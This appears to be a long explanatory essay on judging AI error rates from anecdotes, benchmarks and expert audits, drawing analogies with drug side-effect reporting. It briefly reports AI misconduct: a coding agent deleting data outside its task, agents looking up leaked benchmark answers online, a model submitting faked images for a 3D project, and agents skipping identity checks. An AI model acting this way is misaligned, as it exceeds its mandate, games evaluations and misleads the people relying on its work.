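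Yudkowsky answers that the probability could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker chose these three flips before the first toss, each head doubles the odds and the probability is 89%. If the speaker's rule is to name every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%. If the speaker looked for any three heads to mention, the probability is about 59%, because ten flips nearly always include at least three heads with one coin and usually do with the other. The listener should therefore update on the fact that a speaker using this particular rule said this sentence.

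The same calculation works for an AI failure. Suppose a system errs either 2% or 20% of the time, and both rates seem equally likely before you hear a true story about one wrong answer.

| How the story reached you | Probability that the rate is 20% |
|---|---|
| You asked a colleague about their most recent use | 91% |
| A colleague with 50 uses mentions it if anything goes wrong | 61% |
| A website shows the worst of a million uses | 50%, as before |

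The same wrong answer can appear in all three rows. A million uses will include some terrible answers whether the error rate is 2% or 20%, so the website's example doesn't help distinguish between those rates. The colleague's most recent use is evidence about the rate because nobody picked it for how it turned out.

If you know when a person reports errors, you can also learn from their silence. Suppose the colleague with 50 uses reliably notices errors, always mentions them and has mentioned none. At an error rate of 20%, the chance of 50 uses without an error is about one in 70,000, so the rate is almost certainly 2% rather than 20%. You can learn almost nothing from a stranger's silence, because the stranger may not use the system at all.

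Most people who tell stories about AI don't state their rule for choosing them, and may not have one. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Robin Hanson asked what the typical filters are in particular areas of life, such as what doctors, lawyers or parents tend to pass on. The same question is worth asking about AI, and one can often make a decent guess at the answer. A company announcing a discovery has an obvious reason to leave out failed attempts, while a founder who has just lost his data will naturally look for other people who lost theirs, as Crane did with his list of Cursor's failures.

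A one-sided list can be evidence against the view it was compiled to support. Another commenter on the post, who signs as "g", pointed out that a listener should compare the arguments with what a skilled advocate could be expected to find. If a determined critic searches millions of sessions and finds only a few trivial complaints, that is mild evidence in the system's favour. Similarly, it is evidence against a tool when an enthusiast who has tried it for a year can offer only one minor success, such as a limerick.

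Yudkowsky also warns against using the filter as an excuse to dismiss whatever one dislikes. Someone who answers every failure with "people only post the failures" and every success with "people only post the successes" learns nothing from either. The filter changes how much a story should move an estimate, but knowing about it doesn't recover the cases nobody posted.

### How medicine uses voluntary reports

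People routinely use stories about AI to judge how often it makes errors, whether its error rate is changing, and which of two products has the higher rate. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar kind of evidence for decades. Doctors, companies and patients send in reports of suspected side effects, mostly without anyone having decided in advance whose experience to record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved its drug reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, in March 2026. The FDA warns users that the database contains duplicates, that nobody has verified the reports, that a report doesn't show that the drug caused the event, and that no one can use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes a further disclaimer that the data alone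 can't show whether rates are changing or which of two products has the higher rate.

If exactly one in twenty adverse drug reactions were reported, a regulator could estimate the total by multiplying the reports by twenty. But *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that the extent of under-reporting is unknown and may differ between serious and mild reactions and from drug to drug. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national programme had received reports of only 4%. At one Australian centre, staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions to drugs in a group of 81 patients. A regulator who used one place's reporting rate to estimate the total in the other would be wrong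 by a factor of about 18.

The filter can even change which drugs look most troublesome. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,022 voluntary reports in Germany with 2,215 cases that trained staff had recorded in four emergency departments. Cholesterol-lowering and similar drugs were the most suspected group in the voluntary reports, with 21% of suspicions, but weren't among the top five in the emergency departments, where drugs against blood clots came first. The voluntary reports often concerned drugs that were new or in the news, and the patients were on average 12 years younger. Emergency departments have a filter too, since people with a mild rash tend to stay at home. But staff there set out to record every reaction that met a definition, so a reader knows roughly what the filter is.

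It can also change over time while the product stays the same. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the national centre received an average of six reports a month before any media coverage and 79 a month while television news was running stories about patients who felt worse. They attribute the rise to a nocebo response, in which people feel ill because they expect to. Some of the increase may instead have come from patients who already had symptoms and only now learned where to report them. We can't tell from the number of reports. Either way, reports rose thirteenfold with no known change in the pills. A widely shared story about an AI system could likewise increase reports of errors by making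 users more alert to them and more willing to post about them.

Regulators still collect the reports because they help identify possible risks. Each quarter the FDA publishes a list of potential signals, which are possible risks it has noticed in the reports and is looking into. As FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains, a drug's appearance on the list doesn't mean that it has the risk. The FDA then evaluates the signal and may change the label, restrict the drug or decide that no action is necessary.

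Cetirizine, a common allergy medicine sold as Zyrtec, shows how much a small number of reports can reveal. The FDA (2025) described 209 people who developed severe itching within days of stopping cetirizine or a closely related drug. Users sent in 87% of the reports. The reports are convincing because 93 people said they had restarted the drug and stopped again, and the itching came back in 92 of these cases. The FDA concluded that the evidence supported a causal link and required a warning, but said it could not determine how likely the itching was for someone who stops. Dividing 209 by the more than 60 million packages bought over the counter in 2022 would not give that rate, because the reports span six years, an unknown share of sufferers reported, and nobody knows how many buyers took the drug daily for months and then stopped.

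Reports about GLP-1 drugs, a class that includes the weight-loss medicine Wegovy, turned out differently. In 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking them. The FDA (2026) combined 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients and found no increased risk. It also compared insurance claims from 2.2 million new users of either GLP-1 drugs or another kind of diabetes drug and found no increase in self-harm. It then asked the makers to remove the warning from the three weight-loss products that carried one. The reports could all have been truthful, since some people have suicidal thoughts whatever medicine they take, but only a comparison group could show whether the drugs made such thoughts more common.

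### What anecdotes can establish

A single checked story is enough to refute a universal claim. The PocketOS deletion, for example, refutes the claim that a coding agent will never act outside its task. The selection effect is harmless here, because a counterexample is valid however hard someone had to search for it. Checking matters because a sincere report can blame the wrong program, as the one about Claude Code and the vanishing changes did.

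Anecdotes can also reveal failures that formal tests miss. In early August 2025 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that it investigated and found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

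Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Three unrelated changes had each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. One was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that a bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A user who never left a session idle that long would not have triggered this bug and could honestly have reported that nothing was wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the changes did not affect its API,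 the interface through which other companies' programs use the models, so customers there also had reason to be puzzled by the complaints.

In both cases a rise in complaints was a useful warning, much like a signal on the FDA's quarterly list, but it could have been a false alarm, as the venlafaxine reports suggest. Anthropic settled the question by examining its own systems, which outsiders can't do. Even then, nobody could tell from the number of complaints what share of answers the bugs had degraded.

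When the filter is known, even approximately, a collection can put limits on a rate. The reporting formula also runs backwards. If *s* is the share of failures among the stories, then

*e* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

Suppose half the stories in a work chat describe failures, and everyone there agrees that a failure is two to ten times as likely to be posted as a success. The error rate that the group notices is then between 9% and 33%. That range is wide, but it rules out both 1% and 60%, and it may be enough to decide whether to check the system's work. But this estimate is only as good as the group's opinion of its own posting habits. For posts by strangers, where that ratio could plausibly be anywhere from a half to fifty, the same calculation gives anything from 2% to 67%.

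A counterexample can disprove "never", but it can't show whether something happens in one use in three or one in ten million. People who disagree about AI reliability seldom say "never", though. One says that the system is almost always right and the other that it is wrong more often than not, and both are claims about a rate. Given enough uses, either claim could be true despite a hundred true stories to the contrary. To find out who is closer, someone has to choose which outputs to check before knowing how they turned out, for instance by drawing them at random.

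## Repeated tests of AI systems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. The tester chooses the tasks in advance and counts every attempt, so the total number of attempts is known, and a dramatic failure is no more likely to be recorded than a dull one or a success. If a system fails 30 of 200 tasks, its error rate on those tasks is 15%.

A single run of a benchmark can hide how much a system's answers vary. Rabanser and colleagues recount that New York City's government launched a chatbot in 2024 to advise businesses, and that ten journalists who asked it the same question got different wrong answers. A test that asked the question once would have recorded one failure and missed the variation. Yet benchmarks for agents typically report a single success rate from a single run.

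### The same task more than once

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of other attempts. Two users who each try the task once get opposite results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 42% when *p* is 0.7.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the updated results of Rabanser and colleagues, turns this into a score for outcome consistency:

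consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

This expands to 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is one minus twice the chance that two users disagree. A system that always succeeds or always fails at the task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

| Success rate on the task | Two users get opposite results | Consistency | At least one success in 8 attempts | 8 successes in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
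| 0.3 | 42% | 0.16 | 94% | 0.007% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 0.16 | 99.99% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.64 | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.96 | over 99.99% | 92% |

If a system has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. Its chance of succeeding every time is *p*ᵏ, written pass^k. Pass@k measures capability and pass^k measures reliability, and the two can differ greatly. A system with a success rate of 0.3 will probably solve the task at least once in eight attempts, but it will succeed on all eight in only about one of every 15,000 sets of eight.

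Which figure matters depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer with good tests can generate eight versions of a function and keep one that passes, so pass@k is the relevant number. A company whose agent issues eight refunds an hour needs all eight to be right. Even if the agent gets each refund right 90% of the time, all eight will be right in only 43% of hours.

An average over many tasks can't replace *p* in these formulas, though. An agent with 90% accuracy might have a 90% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. In the second case, two users who try the same task always get the same outcome, and the failures are easy to plan for once found. We can tell these two agents apart only by running the same tasks repeatedly.

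### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues ran agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. The study used its airline tasks, in which the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the remaining 26. The preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tracker lists 15 agents and adds newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

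Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then scored the agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, the four properties in their definition of reliability.

On the tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Allowing for the small number of runs, this means that two attempts at the same task end differently between 8% and 28% of the time. The most accurate agent succeeded 80.0% of the time and had a consistency score of 0.85. If it had an 80% chance of success on every task, two attempts would differ 32% of the time, but its score implies only about 9%. Most of its failures must therefore come from tasks that it fails repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people can keep such tasks for themselves, which they can't do when failures are random.

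An inaccurate agent can still get a high consistency score. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80, because it mostly failed the same tasks each time. The study also found that the agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but often in a different order. The amount of computing they used varied a lot, which makes their cost hard to predict.

Older consistency figures from this project look worse. In *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75%. The preprint's formula mistakenly scored a task zero unless all five outcomes were identical, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. The corrected formula gives the first agent 0.36 and the second 0.04.

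To measure robustness, the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. They divided the agent's accuracy under each change by its normal accuracy. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording did more damage. With reworded instructions, the five agents with accuracy above 70% lost between 5% and 16% of their successes. Two users who phrase the same request differently may therefore get different results, even without random variation between runs.

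Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. The study defines safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does. A language model checked the τ-bench conversations for violations such as skipping an identity check. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The study leaves safety out of the overall score because an average would overrate an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%.

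The overall reliability score is the average of the other three dimensions. Accuracy rises from 16.7% for the least accurate agent to 80.0% for the most accurate, but reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85 between the same two agents. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months of model releases but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that recent gains in capability "have only yielded small improvements in reliability".

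The gain in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. Even a very poor agent scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves little room to improve. The most accurate agent has about 76% fewer failures than the least accurate, and falls about half as far short of a perfect reliability score. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than the first comparison suggests.

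Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons they might be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes, unsupervised work. Finally, reliability may be improving quickly even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years, but the researchers doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

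The evidence is also limited. With 26 tasks, an 80% success rate has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points as an estimate for airline customer service in general, and repeating the same tasks wouldn't reduce the part of that error that comes from the choice of tasks. The study used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and commercial agents such as Claude Code might behave differently. The tracker's results also don't extend to Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading models of late 2026. I expect those models to be more accurate, but it's unclear whether they are more consistent.

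### An exam and a set of freelance projects

The same model can score very differently on different tests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. A reader who saw only one of these scores might expect the model to get most work right or to fail more often than not, depending on which one they saw.

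Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Experts vetted the questions, which are hard even for specialists. Each has a definite answer, so a grader only needs to compare the model's answer with the key.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects such as architectural designs, animations, 3D models and data analyses. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected the projects from 358 freelancers on the job platform Upwork. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

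The 33-point gap therefore isn't a drop in one skill. A project has many parts, and one bad part can make the client reject the whole project. If a project had ten parts and the model had a 92% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the client would accept only 43% of the projects. The projects also require skills the exam doesn't test, such as operating design software and noticing that a drawing looks wrong.

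Neither score shows how often AI will make mistakes in a particular person's work. A student with a physics question and a small firm that wants a product video have some reason to look at different tests, and a lawyer who wants a contract summarised can't learn much from either. The scores also go out of date quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, so a decision a year ago to give up on AI for such projects was probably right but may no longer be.

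A model can also rank first without being good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

### Factual recall in six domains

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers. Its original 6,000 questions covered business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and questions the model declines to answer count as zero. A model that gives more wrong answers than right ones therefore scores below zero.

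No model led in every domain when Artificial Analysis released its test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reports that Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The best overall score it records is only 4.8, which means the leading model gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

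Those rankings are now a year old. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67, even though the company removed questions that had become too easy. The new version breaks the results down by the same six domains and, within software engineering, by programming language. It scales each domain separately, from the worst model to the best, so a lawyer can use the breakdown to choose between models but not to tell whether a given model errs more often in law than in health.

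Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. About 13% of its full answers were therefore wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, so this figure is not an estimate of the error rate in everyday use.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", an easily misread name for the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. The figures above put this rate at a little over half for Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest rate, 4%. A low rate can simply mean that a model declines most questions, as with LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with a rate of 8%. A user who wants an answer as often as possible and one who above all wants to avoid false answers could reasonably choose different models from the same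 results.

### Whether stated confidence can guide trust

If a model could identify its wrong answers, a user could check only those. Rabanser and colleagues tested this ability by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then measured two properties that people often confuse.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. When a well-calibrated agent says 80%, it has succeeded about 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

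An agent can have either property without the other. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every task, so a user can't use it to decide which results to check. Suppose another agent also succeeds 70% of the time, but reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong. It is badly overconfident, but a user who has noticed the pattern could find every error by checking the results with confidence below 92%.

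According to the tracker, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved as much and has in some cases got worse. The agent with the best overall reliability scores 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination. The most accurate agent scores 0.80 for calibration and 0.54 for discrimination, which means its confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures only slightly better than chance.

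As a rough illustration of the difference, suppose an agent fails 25% of its tasks, its confidence scores for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width, and the user checks the quarter of the results with the lowest confidence. At a discrimination of 0.75, the user catches about half of the failures, and the error rate among the unchecked results falls to 17%. At 0.54, the user catches 28% of the failures, barely more than the 25% expected from checking a random quarter, and the error rate falls only to 24%.

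Stated confidence can thus help a user decide what to check first, if someone has measured discrimination for that model on that kind of task. Without that measurement, a model's "I'm 95% sure" deserves little weight. A good record on one benchmark isn't enough, because trends in discrimination differed between GAIA and τ-bench.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Benchmark scores can be too high because the system has found the answers. When the Princeton researchers audited their own set-up for GAIA, they found three ways this could happen. The correct answer to each task was in a file the agent could open. The paths of attached files contained the name "GAIA", which revealed that the task came from a well-known benchmark. In many cases, the agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and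 blocked common sites that host copies.

The audit also found faults that made scores too low. The agent failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. Wrong answer keys also lower scores, and they make an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and reports high confidence. When Rabanser and colleagues restricted τ-bench to the 26 tasks without known errors, accuracy rose for every agent and calibration improved for most.

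One way to detect leaks is to keep some questions secret. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions. On average, the models did 0.2 points worse on the public ones, so there was no sign that they had memorised the published answers.

### Settings that change the result

A score measures a model together with its tools, budget and effort setting. In the July 2026 round of the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models up to $50, because Fable 5 cost more per token. The agents also had a new scaffold, in which a second agent inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% therefore came from better set-ups, and part of Fable 5's lead may have come from its larger budget. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218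 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well above the next model's 8.3%.

Safeguards against misuse can also complicate a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts and others went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who counts refusals as failures measures the product people can use, while one who leaves them out comes closer to measuring the underlying model. Both methods are legitimate, but their scores aren't comparable.

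Small differences in a ranking are often not meaningful. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long tasks in banking, law and consulting, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. These scores don't show which model is better, let alone which would be better for a different firm's contracts.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

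Testers need to grade thousands of outputs, so they tend to choose tasks with a definite answer or an automatic check. AI developers can also train models more easily on such tasks, so models are probably better at them than at equally difficult work that is harder to grade. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models before release, called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 but limited that judgement to "verifiable tasks". Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. METR's main evidence was one task, together with information from Anthropic.

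AI graders would make it affordable to test harder tasks, but they don't yet work well for whole projects. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders on the Remote Labor Index, they ranked the models in roughly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. 新智元 describes a 3D-modelling project for which GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the finished object. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry, and AI graders are weak at operating 3D software.

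Many everyday questions are hard to grade for a different reason. An answer about a news story or a pension can have every date right and still mislead by what it leaves out. Experts have to read the answers one by one to find such errors, because checking them against an answer key won't reveal what is missing.

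## Expert audits of answers on news, law, health and money

In an expert audit, people who know a subject ask questions of AI products that the public uses and grade the answers. Like benchmark testers, auditors choose the questions in advance and count every answer. But careful experts may disagree about which flaws are serious enough to count as errors, so a percentage from an audit means little without knowing what standard its graders used.

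### How journalists graded the news

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with the same 30 questions. The questions were based on what people type into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Most broadcasters translated them into their own language, and each began every question by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

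The graders were 271 journalists from the broadcasters, who didn't know which assistant had written each answer. They rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, whether opinion was distinct from fact, context, and "editorialization", which means adding a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain. For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor slips that wouldn't materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant errors that could. Teams at each broadcaster then checked the evidence for every significant issue.

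The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracies at 20% and missing context at 14%. Many of the factual errors came from old information. More than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Copilot also answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

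The results also varied a lot between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A stable fact and a changing death toll therefore belong to different domains, even though both count as "news".

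The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, which allows a rough comparison between its two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be explained by chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance, given that there were 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably made the improvement look smaller. But the improvement probably also looked larger because the second set of questions was less likely to include stories that were still developing.

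A more recent test of chatbots on news gave much better results. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. A language model wrote the questions each day from that day's BBC articles in six languages, and a program scored the answers, so the test was closer to a benchmark than an expert audit. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%.

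The format explains part of the difference. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Their questions also asked for a single detail, and they did not mark answers down for bad sources, whereas the journalists could fault anything in a long answer. Still, accuracy has probably improved a lot since the EBU and BBC collected their answers. GPT-4o mini, the one older and smaller model in the 2026 test, got 69% of the multiple-choice questions right, while the five newer models got between 85% and 96%.

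### Law, health, money and references

Legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes before they answer, and some of their makers have advertised this as a fix for the invented citations that turn up in court filings. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025) put just over 200 legal questions to three of these tools in 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The hallucination rate was 17% for both Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, 33% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, and 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal database. Lexis+ AI was more useful than Ask Practical Law AI despite having the same rate, because it answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

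For a study in BMJ Open, researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 health questions in February 2025, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional advice to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Thirty percent of the answers were somewhat problematic and another 20% were highly problematic. About 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers were to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, rather than to questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

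The figure for money comes from Saturn, a British company that provides AI to financial advisers. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Saturn ran 121 questions five times each on 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The questions covered topics such as mortgages, student loans, pensions and inheritance tax. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. The 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time on average. Randall doesn't mention who or what graded the more than 10,000 answers, which is a serious gap because the result depends so much on the grading.

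Academic references are easier to grade because a librarian can check whether a paper exists. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia asked ChatGPT for six literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, and checked all 176 citations. Mallett (2025), in *Study*, reports that 35 of them, or 20%, were to works that don't exist. Of the 141 real ones, 64 had mistakes such as a wrong date or page number, which left 77 accurate citations.

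| Audit | Products and date | Questions | Who graded | What counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: EBU and BBC | Free ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (2.5 Flash) and Perplexity, May–June 2025 | 30, from real searches; 2,709 answers | 271 journalists | A significant issue on any of the five criteria | 45% |
| News: Suzgun and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, February 2026 | 2,100, written by a model from BBC articles | A program | Choosing a wrong option out of five | 12% |
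| Law: Magesh and colleagues | Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, 2024 | Just over 200, some with false premises | The researchers | Wrong law, or a source that doesn't support the claim | 17–33% |
| Health: BMJ Group | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok, February 2025 | 50, designed to provoke bad advice; 250 answers | The researchers | Advice that could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 50% (20% highly problematic) |
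| Money: Randall | 17 current models, free and paid, 2026 | 121, five times each | Saturn; method not reported | Any required item missing or wrong | 57% |
| References: Mallett | ChatGPT, version not reported, 2025 | 6 literature reviews; 176 citations | The researchers | A work that doesn't exist, or a wrong detail | 20% invented, 56% invented or inaccurate |

Each row of the table has a different definition of an error, a different way of choosing questions and a different set of products. Any of these could change the result by more than the differences between the rows, so the last column doesn't show that chatbots are worst at money, a little better at health and better still at news.

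### The same answers under different definitions

The EBU and BBC audit shows how much the definition of a faulty answer matters. Journalists gave each of the 2,709 answers several grades, and found that 81% had some issue, 45% had a significant issue, and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that AI gets the news wrong four times in five or one time in five.

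The definition also changes which assistant looks worst. The facts column below comes from the audit's raw counts and excludes misquotations, which the 20% figure includes.

| Share of answers with a significant issue | Any kind | Sourcing | Context | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 16% |

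Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors but did far worse than the others overall, almost entirely because of its sourcing. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made claims such as "according to Radio France" without a link to verify them. The EBU and BBC suggest that the request to use a broadcaster's own reporting may have triggered these sourcing problems, and few ordinary users would ask for that. Without Gemini, the audit's headline figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

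Other audits show a similar spread. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, which is still a lot, but most of the failing answers must have failed for some other reason.

In medicine, the gap between the share of answers with any flaw and the share with a dangerous one can be even wider. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* graded 90 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about procedural sedation, which uses drugs to keep a patient calm and comfortable during a procedure. Only four answers contained no "confabulation", the study's word for unsupported statements. Another 84 had only minor ones, typically an overly broad generalisation or an incomplete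 point. Two had moderate ones, and none had a major one that could mislead a clinician. A report on this study could accurately say that 96% of answers contained confabulations or that no answer was seriously misleading.

Serious errors do sometimes occur, though. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of four chatbots' answers to patients' questions. Depending on the chatbot, between 22% and 43% of the answers were problematic, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes failures including a recommendation that infants drink water, which can be dangerous for them, and an answer about miscarriage that left out emergency precautions, an omission that can be as harmful as a false statement.

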